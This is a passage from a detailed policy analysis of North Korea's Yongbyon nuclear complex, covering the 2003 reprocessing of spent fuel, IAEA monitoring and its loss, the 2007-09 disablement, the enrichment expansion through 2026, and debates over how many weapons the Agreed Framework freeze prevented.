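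The remaining doubt would have been fairly small in early 2003, when North Korea had no other known stock of spent rods. It might have had an undeclared core from 1989, but it would have had little reason to leave that fuel unprocessed for 13 years. The risk increased in the spring of 2005, when North Korea unloaded another 8,000 rods from the restarted reactor. A detailed gamma spectrum could still have helped, because fuel from 2005 would have contained far more short-lived isotopes than fuel from 1994.

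### How fast the cans could be emptied

Inspectors could check the cans only if North Korea left them alone, so Wolfsthal also estimated how long it would take to empty them. The pond had four stations for opening and filling cans. With all four in use, he thought that crews could safely empty at most 8 to 10 cans a day:

400 cans ÷ 10 a day = 40 days

400 cans ÷ 8 a day = 50 days

But two of the stations were in poor condition or did not work, and North Korean technicians had never used a third one efficiently. With only one good station, the work would take up to four times as long, or 160 to 200 days. Wolfsthal noted that the technicians could also take shortcuts when they were in a hurry. He therefore estimated one to six months, and said the time could double if they tried to refill the cans to deceive inspectors.

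The reprocessing plant would probably have slowed the work more than the pond would have, unless the pond equipment was as bad as Wolfsthal feared. North Korean officials later said that the plant could process 375 kilograms of uranium a day, which is about 60 rods at 6.2 kilograms each, or three cans. Crews with four working stations could have emptied cans about three times as fast as the plant could process the fuel. With one station, they would have emptied 2 to 2.5 cans a day, slightly fewer than the plant could process.

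The roughly 2,600 rods needed for one significant quantity contained 16 tonnes of uranium, which the plant could process in about 43 days. If North Korea started in mid-January, as it said, it would have separated its first 8 kilograms of plutonium around the end of February. Other governments would therefore have had nearly ten weeks to act after it cut the seals at the pond.

### Signs of reprocessing in 2003

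Without inspectors, outsiders had to judge what was happening at Yongbyon from satellite images, gas in the air and North Korea's statements. By the end of January, according to press reports, US satellites had photographed trucks that seemed to be moving fuel rods at the site. The trucks could have been carrying spent fuel to the reprocessing plant or fresh fuel to the reactor.

Commercial images from 15 and 28 January showed smoke from the coal-fired plant that supplies steam to the reprocessing plant, and steam escaping from the pipe between them. GlobalSecurity's page *Yongbyon (Nyongbyon) Radiochemical Laboratory* describes this as possible preparation for reprocessing. The dates fit North Korea's later account of a mid-January start. But reprocessing plants also use steam for maintenance and waste treatment, and two images cannot show that the plant ran for months. South Korean officials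 also detected smoke in late April, but *Gov't Confirms Smoke at NK Nuclear Plant* (2003) reports a presidential spokesman saying it was difficult to conclude from the smoke that reprocessing had started.

North Korea's statements kept changing. In April its officials first said they were reprocessing the rods, then said they were only "going forward to reprocess" them, according to PBS NewsHour (2003). The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that Li Gun, North Korea's envoy at talks that month, had said the work was almost finished. In July North Korean diplomats told the US official Jack Pritchard that they had completed it, and in October the foreign ministry said so publicly.

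The best physical evidence was krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes when workers cut up and dissolve the rods. It is a good indicator because it does not react with other substances and is hard to capture (Schoeppner 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*). Its half-life is 10.8 years, so about 57 percent of the krypton-85 in the 1994 fuel remained in early 2003, less any that had leaked from damaged rods.

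That July a Pentagon official told Fox News that US intelligence had detected krypton-85 near Yongbyon. This was strong evidence that North Korea had reprocessed some fuel, but not that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods. Wind dilutes the gas, and decades of reprocessing elsewhere have left a high background level in the atmosphere. Schoeppner concludes that air samples taken at a distance can help verify that a plant is shut down, but are generally unsuitable for measuring how much plutonium it has separated.

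Governments therefore continued to disagree about how much of the fuel North Korea had reprocessed. South Korea's intelligence service thought it had reprocessed only a "small portion" of the rods. On 2 October Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said that the United States had no evidence that North Korea had reprocessed them, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003). This seems to contradict the krypton report, unless Powell meant there was no evidence for the claim that the work was finished.

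Some US officials also suspected that the krypton had come from a second, secret plant. Such a plant was technically possible. Schoeppner cites a design for a crude reprocessing plant that a country could build inside an ordinary industrial building in four to six months, with no visible sign of it from outside. But North Korea had little need for a second plant, because it already had a working one some 400 metres from the pond and had expelled the inspectors. Nobody has since publicly shown that a second plant existed.

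### What Hecker saw in January 2004

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, was the first outside specialist to look into the spent fuel pond after the inspectors left. He visited Yongbyon on 8 January 2004 with an unofficial American group led by John Lewis of Stanford University, and described the visit to the US Senate two weeks later. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004), Hecker separated what his hosts told him from what he saw for himself. He thought they had invited him because they feared that the US government did not believe their claims about reprocessing.

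A thin sheet of ice covered the pond. The plates that had locked the cans in place were gone, many cans were missing and many others were open. When Hecker asked about the cans that were still closed, his hosts let him choose one and open it under water, and it was empty.

One empty can would have been weak evidence by itself, because Hecker would have had a two-in-three chance of picking an empty one even if a third of the closed cans had still contained fuel. The missing and open cans were more convincing, and he concluded that all the fuel was gone. North Korea might have moved it to another store, but he thought this would have been a serious health and safety hazard. He asked to see the building where fuel enters the reprocessing plant, but his hosts said it was not available.

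They told him that crews had taken the rods out of the cans, put them in metal baskets and driven them to the reprocessing plant every day in shielded casks. They said that about half the American cans had leaked. If this was true, inspectors would have learned very little from testing the gas inside the cans, even if North Korea had never opened them.

Staff at the reprocessing plant said they had processed all the rods in one run from mid-January to the end of June 2003. Their figures were consistent, because 50 tonnes of fuel would take 133 days at 375 kilograms a day and they had about 166. Hecker found the plant in good repair and the staff competent, but he could not tell from the corridor whether the plant had operated the previous year.

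In a conference room, Hecker's hosts then produced a wooden box with two glass jars. They said one contained 150 grams of a green plutonium compound and the other 200 grams of plutonium metal, shaped like a small funnel. The jar with the metal was heavy and slightly warm in an unheated building, and a radiation counter clicked near the box. Hecker thought this was consistent with plutonium but could not confirm it.

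A laboratory could have confirmed that the sample was plutonium and dated it. By the formula used to expose North Korea's false declaration in 1992, plutonium separated in mid-2003 would have contained about 3 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, and plutonium from the 1990 run about 95. The centre's director, Ri Hong Sop, told Hecker that this was the ratio to measure, but nobody in the group had the equipment.

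Hecker saw from the control room and the steam above the cooling tower that the 5 MWe reactor was running. The staff said they had restarted it in February 2003 and now relied on it to heat the town, which had lost its 10,000-tonne annual share of the fuel oil. The heating claim was more credible than the claim about electricity, because that much oil gives an average of about 13 megawatts of heat over a year and the reactor produced 25.

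Hecker drove past the 50 MWe reactor twice and saw that it was in terrible condition, with cracked concrete, a badly corroded exhaust tower and no cranes. His hosts said it had been within a year of completion when work stopped in 1994, and the director was dismayed at what eight years of neglect had done to it. Hecker was unsure how much of it was salvageable. He concluded that North Korea could not raise its plutonium output much above 6 kilograms a year without a major construction project there or at the 200 MWe reactor, which he did not visit.

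### Accounting for plutonium after reprocessing

Once North Korea had dissolved the rods, inspectors could no longer restore the old record by checking cans and would have had to reconstruct what had happened in the reprocessing plant. Wolfsthal suggested adding up any undissolved fuel, the material still inside the plant's equipment, and the plutonium and waste the plant had produced, then comparing the total with the fuel known to have been in the pond.

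The main problem was that nobody had measured how much plutonium the pond contained. Albright estimated 25 kilograms, plus or minus 8. North Korea could therefore have shown inspectors 25 kilograms and kept as much as another 8, a significant quantity, without their knowing.

The waste might have provided a check, but Hecker's hosts told him that they had mixed it with the waste from the 1990 run. North Korea had said that the 1990 run used about 80 rods, and the new waste came from about a hundred times as many. If they had mixed the waste, North Korea had probably ruined much of the evidence in the tanks that the IAEA had spent eight years trying to preserve. Hecker could not confirm this because he did not see the tanks.

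Inspectors also found the plant changed when they eventually returned. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) lists new machinery for stripping cladding from fuel, new columns for the first stage of separation, and a line for turning plutonium oxide into metal. The metal line supports North Korea's statement to Hecker that it had first meant to store the plutonium as oxide and then decided to make metal for weapons. Operators said that later work on the metal was done elsewhere, so at least some of the plutonium had left the buildings that inspectors knew.

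North Korea very likely reprocessed most or all of the 8,000 rods in 2003. The pond was empty, krypton-85 was in the air, and the plant had the capacity to do the work in the time North Korea said it took. The IAEA noted in its 2022 report that the run had lasted about as long as later ones, four to five months. But no inspector saw the work or measured the plutonium recovered.

### The nuclear test of October 2006

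North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel rods again in the spring of 2005 and reportedly reprocessed them between June and October. At 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, about two years of operation would have added about 12 kilograms to the roughly 25 from the older rods.

On 9 October 2006 North Korea exploded a plutonium device in a tunnel at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. It had reportedly told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons, but the US government put the yield at less than 1 kiloton. The first US plutonium test, in 1945, had a yield of about 20 kilotons. The small size of the explosion initially raised doubts about whether it was nuclear. A US military aircraft then detected radioactive debris, and two weeks after the test a monitoring station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that analysts traced to North Korea.

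The test showed that North Korea could build a nuclear device that worked at least in part. In January 2004 Hecker had seen nothing to convince him that it could. The test did not show where the plutonium came from. North Korea might have used material it had separated before 1992, but the undeclared plutonium from those years probably came to less than 10 kilograms, and one explosion would have used up a large part of that. The rods from the pond are therefore the more likely source.

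The explosion came less than four years after North Korea cut the seals on the spent fuel pond. Two months before the explosion, the IAEA told its members that it had been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since its inspectors left.

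## The second monitored shutdown and the years without inspectors, 2007 to 2026

Nine months after the nuclear test, IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon to do much the same work as before. They returned under a deal reached in the Six-Party Talks, the negotiations over North Korea's weapons among the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut and seal its Yongbyon plants in return for an initial 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. It shut down the 5 MWe reactor on 15 July, and two days later the agency confirmed that all five plants covered by the first freeze were idle.

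The inspectors worked under a new "ad hoc arrangement", which the IAEA Board authorised on 9 July. The arrangement left the old dispute over the safeguards agreement unresolved.

### What the inspectors regained

The agency again used seals, cameras and photographs, and added radiation monitors at the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The agency's terms were better in some respects than in the 1990s. The IAEA reported that August that North Korea had agreed to let inspectors into any location at the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant. During the first freeze, North Korea had kept them out of some support buildings for years. The agency also monitored the liquid waste at the reprocessing plant, although North Korea said operators had already mixed the old waste with the new.

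The inspectors also had more cameras this time. Diplomats told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that the reprocessing plant alone had about 100 seals and 20 to 25 cameras. In December 2002 the IAEA had 15 cameras in all.

North Korea also stopped maintaining the plants. Yongbyon officials told Hecker in February 2008 that they could not maintain the sealed equipment and would lose the ability to restart it if this went on for long. During the first freeze, they had run the mixers every month.

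Outside the five plants, the inspectors had less access than before. They could enter the store for fresh fuel rods but could not verify the material in it. The arrangement did not cover the research reactor, the two small assemblies or the minor locations around the country, all of which had been open to inspection until 2002. It also did not cover the plutonium that North Korea had already separated, so the country could keep making warheads while its plants were shut down.

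### Disabling the plants

In October 2007 the six governments agreed on disablement, a step the first freeze had not included. North Korean crews, supervised by American specialists, would remove or cut enough equipment to make a restart slow. US officials wanted a restart to take 12 months. In return, North Korea would receive a million tons of fuel oil or other aid of equal value.

The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2009) lists 11 steps, and crews completed eight of them. At the fuel fabrication plant they took out three dissolving tanks, seven conversion furnaces, two casting furnaces and eight lathes. At the reprocessing plant they cut two of the four steam lines and removed the machinery that brought fuel in and cut it open. They left the shielded cells and plutonium laboratories alone, because about 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste was still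 in the plant and would need treatment. At the reactor they cut cooling pipes and stripped the cooling tower, which North Korea then blew up in June 2008.

The slowest step was unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. Crews began in December 2007 at 80 rods a day, a rate that would have finished the job in 100 days. North Korea soon cut the pace to 30 a day, and later to 15, complaining that the other governments were late in meeting their commitments under the deal. By April 2009 crews had removed about 6,400 rods, working far more slowly than in 1994.

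North Korea put all the removed equipment into storage. In Hecker's *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (2008), he called this a hedge in case the deal failed, though he believed that the leadership had decided to end plutonium production if the other governments did their part. Slides from a later Hecker talk, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, show how much the restart time depended on fuel:

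| Fuel for the restart | Other work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 rods still in the reactor | None, running without a cooling tower | Weeks |
| The same, plus 2,000 fresh rods | New cooling tower | About 3 months |
| A full load, using rods made for the 50 MWe reactor | New cladding and a new cooling tower | 6 to 12 months |
| 8,000 newly made rods | Restored fuel plant | 12 months or more |

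Only the last row met the American target, and that row applies only if North Korea gave up its fresh fuel, which it never agreed to do. The United States wanted the fuel rods either bent so that they would no longer fit in the reactor or sold abroad. A South Korean team came to discuss a purchase in January 2009, but North Korea was asking a high price. The fuel mattered more than the cooling tower, although the tower's demolition got more attention. North Korea changed the cooling system and restarted the reactor without a tower in 2013.

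Hecker made one proposal that went against the whole design of the shutdown. He suggested letting North Korea reprocess the unloaded fuel under IAEA supervision and then shipping out 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, instead of 50 tonnes of corroding, highly radioactive rods. The technical case was good, because someone would have to reprocess the rods eventually and canning them again would be a huge job. The risk was that North Korea might throw the inspectors out after separating the plutonium and before shipping it.

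### The argument over wider verification

In May 2008 North Korea gave the United States almost 19,000 pages of operating records for the reactor and the reprocessing plant. They went back to 1986 and were the kind of records the IAEA had requested throughout the 1990s. On 26 June North Korea submitted a declaration of its nuclear programme, reportedly listing 37 kilograms of plutonium. It had given the Americans a figure of 30 kilograms the previous November, and Hecker's own estimate was 40 to 50. These figures differed by up to 20 kilograms, more than two significant quantities, and documents alone could not resolve the difference.

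In July the United States proposed that inspectors have full access "upon request" to any site in North Korea, declared or not. North Korea called this coercive. It also wanted to come off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, but Washington would not remove it until the two sides agreed on verification. In August North Korea began reversing the disablement work. In September, according to the IAEA (2008), it had the inspectors remove their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant and said it would bring in nuclear material within a week. In October it barred them from every plant at Yongbyon but let them stay at the site.

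The pressure worked. On 11 October Washington announced new verification terms and took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and crews went back to disabling the plants. Under the terms, set out in the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008), experts could visit all declared sites and take samples, but they could visit undeclared sites only by "mutual consent", so North Korea could refuse.

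US officials conceded that even these terms were mostly verbal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nuke talks with N. Korea hit roadblock*. In December the six governments met in Beijing for four days to put them in writing, but North Korea would not sign. According to Arms Control Today, North Korea insisted that verification belonged to a later phase, and the existing agreements did not in fact require a written protocol at that point. Japan, South Korea and the United States had mainly wanted a written promise on sampling.

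North Korea had learned to be careful with samples. In 2007 it had handed over pieces of aluminium tube to prove that it had not used them for enrichment, but American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on them, and more on the operating records. The traces might have been on the tubes when North Korea bought them, but the result was still embarrassing. Officials told Hecker that their military was extremely unhappy about the visit to the tube factory, and that no one would get in again.

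### The second expulsion

Monitoring ended in April 2009 over a dispute unrelated to the plants. North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April. The UN Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April, and the next day North Korea told the inspectors it was ending all cooperation. The inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras on 15 April and left the country on 16 April, according to the IAEA (2009). The American team also had to leave. North Korea tested a second nuclear device on 25 May.

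| | First freeze | Second shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eight years, November 1994 to December 2002 | 21 months, July 2007 to April 2009 |
| Facilities covered | Five plants | The same five, plus access to the fresh fuel store |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | About 25 kg | 7 to 8 kg |
| Separated plutonium outside the monitoring | Probably less than 10 kg, and perhaps almost none | 30 to 50 kg |
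| Notice before seals came off | Nine days | One day |
| Notice before inspectors left | 19 days | Two days |
| Time to restart reprocessing, by North Korea's account | About three weeks | Ten days |
| Time to restart the reactor | About two months | Not tried until 2013, then about four months |

The restart times are measured from the removal of the seals, except for the four months in 2013, which are measured from North Korea's announcement that it would restart the reactor.

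Disablement did little to slow the reprocessing plant. Outside experts had expected a restart to take six to eight weeks, but North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing on 25 April. Nobody could check this. If it was true, either the estimates were too long or crews had done some of the preparation the previous autumn. North Korea said it finished at the end of August.

The reactor's history is harder to interpret. It stayed off for more than four years after the inspectors left, while North Korea put its effort elsewhere. Hecker judged in 2010 that the country could have restarted it in about six months and had chosen not to.

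### The centrifuge hall

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Hecker, John Lewis and Robert Carlin to the fuel fabrication plant. From an observation deck, they saw more than a thousand centrifuges in two long halls. Hecker had expected a few small groups of machines at most. He called the sight "stunning" in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010).

The chief process engineer said that the halls held 2,000 centrifuges in six linked groups, or cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. Hecker calculated that they could make up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched reactor fuel a year or, if engineers rearranged the pipes, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. His hosts said the plant was running, but he could not confirm that. The IAEA saw signs consistent with operation only from early 2012.

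Hecker later worked out that he had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was the workshop for metal fuel rods, to check that crews had disabled it. IAEA inspectors last had access to the fuel plant on 15 April 2009. North Korea said that it started building the hall that month and finished it a few days before the Americans came, so the conversion from a monitored workshop to a finished centrifuge plant took at most 19 months. Disablement may have helped the conversion by clearing old machinery off the floor.

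The 19 months show how quickly a building can be converted, not how long an enrichment programme takes to build. An inspector walking through once a month would have noticed the enrichment hall. Without inspectors, it went undetected until North Korea chose to show it, even though Yongbyon was among the most closely watched places in the country.

On 29 February 2012, after talks with the United States, North Korea announced a moratorium on enrichment at Yongbyon and said that the IAEA could monitor it while the dialogue remained productive (IAEA 2012). This might have let inspectors see the enrichment hall, but they never went.

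### What the IAEA can tell from a distance

Since April 2009 the agency has relied on satellite images, published material and what its staff remember of the site. The results vary widely by type of plant.

The IAEA can follow the 5 MWe reactor fairly well, because a running reactor has to get rid of its heat. The agency used discharges of cooling water and similar signs to date three periods of operation: August 2013 to October 2015, December 2015 to December 2018, and July 2021 onwards.

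To monitor the reprocessing plant, analysts time how long its steam plant runs. In 2016 and 2021 the steam plant ran for about as long as it takes to reprocess a full core, and chemicals were delivered, so the agency judged both periods consistent with reprocessing. In the spring of 2018 it ran too briefly for a full core, which pointed to maintenance or waste treatment. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't measure plutonium.

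Enrichment is harder to monitor without inspectors. In August 2021 workers removed the cooling units from the Yongbyon centrifuge hall. This could have meant that the plant had shut down, but other signs of activity continued, and the agency thought the plant might have a different cooling system. That September workers began building an annex that would enlarge the building by about a third. The agency saw the walls and roof go up but could not determine what the annex was for.

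The IAEA can no longer account for all of the reactor's fuel. The remaining stock of fresh rods that inspectors saw in 2009 was too small for the three cores the reactor has used since 2013, and the fuel plant could not have made more with the equipment they saw there. North Korea must therefore have restored or replaced the production line, or had rods that inspectors did not know about. The IAEA reported in 2022 that it could not determine the source.

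### Yongbyon in 2026

On 3 June 2026, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un visited a new enrichment plant. State media published photographs but did not give the location. In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA identified the plant as a two-storey building at Yongbyon by matching the photographs to satellite images taken during construction. According to Reuters' *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*, the photographs indicate cascades on both floors, and the agency estimated that the building has room for up to 28. The IAEA also reported signs that an annex at Kangson, the enrichment site near Pyongyang, had been operating since January.

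Analysts did better this time than in 2010. Before Kim's visit, the IAEA had noticed that the new building's power supply and cooling resembled those at Kangson, and suspected its purpose. But such comparisons work only when North Korea repeats a known design in a new building. The 2010 hall was inside an old building, and a tunnel might hide both a plant's shape and its cooling units.

On 18 November, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board that North Korea had started building another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported his statement.

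Estimates of output start from the size of these buildings. VERTIC, a verification research group in London, put North Korea's total enrichment capacity, including the new plant, at 90,900 separative work units a year. That would be enough to produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

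375 kg ÷ 28 kg per significant quantity = about 13 significant quantities a year

The figure could be much too high or too low. VERTIC's numbers work out to about 240 units of work per kilogram. At the 190 units used in the earlier calculation for 2002, the same machines would make about 480 kilograms. If the new plant is only partly equipped, or if North Korea uses some of the capacity for reactor fuel, the true output is lower. Nobody outside the country has measured how well the centrifuges work. Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms* reported that Grossi expected the increase to be significant but said it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

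Plutonium now adds little by comparison. The 5 MWe reactor can still make about 6 kilograms in a full year, or three-quarters of a significant quantity. A newer light-water reactor beside it, rated at 100 megawatts of heat, was operating again after a shutdown between August and November 2025. It also produces plutonium, but this plutonium is less suitable for bombs, and North Korea would have to adapt its reprocessing plant to recover it.

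On these figures, shutting the 5 MWe reactor and the reprocessing plant again, as in 1994, would stop only about a twentieth of North Korea's potential output of weapons material. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in March 2026 that the country already had about 60 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

### What a new freeze would have to cover

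| What inspectors would have to monitor | During the first freeze | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Known centrifuge plants | None known | Two at Yongbyon and one at Kangson |
| Undeclared centrifuge plants | Suspected | Number unknown |
| Production of uranium hexafluoride gas | Undeclared | North Korea said in 2010 that it made its own |
| Centrifuge workshops | Undeclared | North Korea said in 2010 that it made all the parts |
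| Light-water reactor and its fuel | Not built | Operating |
| Uranium mining and milling | Outside the freeze | Active at Pyongsan in 2022 |
| Separated plutonium and enriched uranium | Little or none known | Large stocks that nobody has measured |
| Plants that make metal for weapons | Not identified | A plutonium line seen in 2007, with later stages elsewhere |

The known centrifuge plants would be easier to monitor than the workshops that make centrifuges. Hecker thought that inspectors or instruments inside the Yongbyon hall could readily determine whether it was making reactor fuel or bomb material, and it would be simpler still to confirm that the machines had stopped. The workshops matter because a country that can still make centrifuges can equip a second plant while the first is under seal.

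### The 2026 freeze proposals

In 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed giving North Korea relief from sanctions in exchange for a freeze on its nuclear programme. The main argument for a freeze is that a full disarmament deal would take years to negotiate, even if North Korea wanted one, and its stockpile could keep growing in the meantime. VERTIC estimates that each year without an agreement could add about 13 significant quantities of uranium.

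The main objection to a freeze is that it cannot cover hidden sites. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said that North Korea had four enrichment facilities running every day. The IAEA has publicly identified three, and one of those, the new building at Yongbyon, was apparently still being fitted out after he spoke. If he was right, and was not counting separate halls at one site, at least one plant is missing from the public list, and probably two are. A hidden plant no bigger than the 2010 hall could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. The best terms North Korea has ever discussed, those of October 2008, would have let it keep inspectors out of such a plant.

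This is a serious limit, but a freeze at the three known plants could still stop a large amount of production. The objection is more relevant to how much such a freeze is worth. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Part II Technical Note on Reaching a Denuclearization Agreement with North Korea* supports substantial incentives for a first step. It opposes lifting the main sanctions until North Korea has accounted for all its nuclear and long-range missile facilities, accepted inspections and begun dismantling plants. But in every negotiation since 1992, North Korea has refused to give a full account first.

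North Korea has shown no interest in a freeze on these terms. Its mission in Vienna said in September 2025 that the country's status as a nuclear weapons state was irreversible and that the IAEA had no legal right to interfere. During his visit in June 2026, Kim called for production of weapons material to grow further. He has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's nuclear status. In November President Donald Trump said he was eager to meet Kim while in Asia for a regional summit, but his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said no meeting was scheduled. As of 18 November, North Korea had not replied.

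## Disputes over whether the freeze worked and why it ended

Thomas Hubbard helped negotiate the Agreed Framework and was the US ambassador to South Korea when it collapsed. In an interview for PBS's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003), he said that without the freeze North Korea might have built as many as 100 nuclear warheads by then. He also called the deal a failure, because North Korea still wanted nuclear weapons and was pursuing them by another route. The two judgments are consistent because the first is about plutonium at Yongbyon and the second is about the purpose of the whole agreement.

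### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Hubbard did not explain how he got to 100, but the estimated output of the reactors gives a way to check it. For the 5 MWe reactor alone, eight years at 6 kilograms a year gives:

8 years × 6 kg = 48 kg

This figure is probably somewhat high. In the eight years before the freeze, the reactor had made only about 28 kilograms of plutonium if it used one core, or 36 if it used two.

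The freeze also kept North Korea from separating the roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium already in the spent fuel pond. Together with the plutonium that the idle reactor did not make, this comes to 73 kilograms, or about 15 weapons at 5 kilograms each. North Korea permanently lost only the plutonium that was never made. It separated the plutonium in the pond in 2003, so the freeze delayed that separation by eight years.

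Any larger figure depends on when North Korea would have finished its two bigger reactors. William Perry gave completion dates of 1995 for the 50 MWe reactor and 1996 for the 200 MWe reactor. Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, judged that all three reactors would probably have been able to make weapons-grade plutonium by about 2000.

The table below gives plutonium totals up to the end of 2002, assuming that each new reactor started up on the 1 January after its completion and produced plutonium at Albright's lower rates, 40 kilograms a year for the 50 MWe reactor and 140 for the 200 MWe reactor. Every total includes the 73 kilograms from the small reactor and the pond.

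| Larger reactors finished | Plutonium (kg) | Weapons if all of it was separated | Weapons with one reprocessing line | Weapons with two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 MWe in 2000 | 153 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 50 MWe in 1995 | 353 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Both in 2000 | 433 | 87 | 38 | 64 |
| 50 MWe in 1995, 200 MWe in 1996 | 1,193 | 239 | 93 | 171 |

The last two columns allow for the limits of the reprocessing plant. Albright and Higgins put its capacity in 1994 at 60 to 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, and North Korea was finishing a second line that would have doubled this. If both big reactors had started in 2001, one line could have separated the 61 kilograms available by then and about 65 more in each of the next two years:

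61 kg + 2 × 65 kg = 191 kg, or about 38 weapons

Even this is generous, because fuel has to spend time in the reactor and then in a pond before workers can reprocess it.

A stock of 100 weapons would have needed about 500 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA said in a November 2002 paper that the two larger reactors would make about 275 kilograms a year. At that rate, they would have needed to run for only a year and a half. But North Korea would also have had to expand its reprocessing far beyond two lines, run the Taechon reactor for weapons rather than electricity, and build bombs as fast as it separated the plutonium. With Perry's early dates, however, a single reprocessing line working almost continuously would have been nearly enough.

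Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense during the 1994 crisis, gave a lower figure of about 50 bombs in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). His estimate is easier to defend because it does not depend on the Taechon reactor. North Korea could have made 250 kilograms of plutonium if it had finished the 50 MWe reactor by mid-1998, and its officials told Hecker that this reactor had been within a year of completion in 1994. The Taechon reactor would have been a much bigger task for a country whose economy, according to Hubbard, was shrinking by about 5 percent a year.

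All these figures are also based on the assumption that the United States would have let North Korea continue its nuclear program. Carter recalled that in 1994 Perry ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional air strikes. Pentagon officials were confident that the strikes would work, but thought North Korea might respond by starting a war that could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. The alternative to the freeze might therefore have been a war and few new weapons. A count of prevented bombs doesn't include the benefit of avoiding a war, which was a large part of what the deal's supporters valued.

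### What the freeze left in place

After eight years of the freeze, North Korea still had its small reactor, its reprocessing plant and its spent fuel. In 2003 it needed only about five months to separate the plutonium from that fuel. Nobody had established how much plutonium it had made before 1992.

North Korea was buying centrifuge equipment for a plant that the freeze did not cover. The CIA believed that North Korea's weapons programme had continued throughout the freeze. Carter, who defended the deal, accepted that it provided no regular checks for a weapons laboratory or an enrichment plant elsewhere in the country.

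*Beyond the Agreed Framework*, published by critics of the deal at the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, projected that North Korea might make as many as 30 weapons from enriched uranium before 2009 even if it kept the freeze. The CIA's estimate of two weapons a year from the middle of the decade implied only about eight by the end of 2008. Outsiders have no firm evidence that North Korea had made even that many.

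Under the same projection, ending the freeze would add 45 to 60 weapons by 2009. So by the critics' own numbers, the freeze would have prevented more weapons than enrichment could supply. The critics were right that extending the Agreed Framework would not be enough, but that was a reason to add limits on enrichment rather than give up the limits on plutonium.

In April 2000 the House Policy Committee complained that the light-water reactors North Korea was to receive would produce enough plutonium for 65 bombs a year. Albright and Higgins agreed with that quantity but pointed out that the three gas-graphite reactors could have produced enough for 40 to 55 weapons a year, and of better quality. North Korea had no plant suited to reprocessing light-water fuel, and the supply agreement allowed the consortium to demand that the spent fuel leave the country.

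### When the oil and the reactors arrived

North Korea did receive oil throughout the freeze, as critics complained, although it often came late. In 1999 the GAO counted 1.9 million tons delivered, at a cost of $222 million.

| Delivery year | Oil delivered (tons) | Cost | When the year's deliveries ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | $15.8 million | October 1995, on time |
| 1996 | 500,000 | $67.4 million | October 1996, on time |
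| 1997 | 500,327 | $65.0 million | January 1998, three months late |
| 1998 | 499,910 | $48.7 million | February 1999, four months late |
| 1999, to July | 246,777 | $25.5 million | Half delivered, with three months left |

If KEDO kept to its quota until it stopped deliveries in late 2002, it would have delivered about 3.6 million tons of oil in total. State Department officials told the GAO that North Korea had perhaps used 5 percent of the oil for purposes the deal did not allow.

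The delays came from a shortage of money. In 1995 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told Congress to expect a US contribution of $20 million to $30 million a year. But a full year's oil cost $49 million to $67 million, and other countries gave less than Washington had hoped. By July 1998 KEDO was $38 million or $47 million in debt, depending on the estimate, and had delivered only 152,000 tons of that year's oil.

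Craig Thomas, who chaired the 1998 Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, said there that North Korea had begun maintenance at its reprocessing plant because KEDO had fallen behind. That May, North Korea's foreign ministry had warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences if the United States did not meet its obligations.

The reactors fell much further behind. They were supposed to cost about $4.6 billion. According to Aoki's *KEDO* (2017), South Korea offered to pay 70 percent, or about $3.2 billion, and Japan promised about $1 billion. Nobody had committed to pay the remaining $400 million or so. North Korea was to repay the cost over 20 years without interest, though some KEDO members doubted that it would.

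| Date | Progress on the reactors |
|---|---|
| October 1994 | Agreed Framework sets a target of 2003 |
| December 1995 | KEDO and North Korea sign the supply agreement |
| August 1997 | Preliminary construction contract, and work begins on preparing the site |
| 1999 | Main construction contract |
| September 2001 | Excavation for the reactor buildings |
| 7 August 2002 | First concrete for the first reactor |
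| 1 December 2003 | KEDO suspends construction |
| 31 May 2006 | KEDO ends the project |

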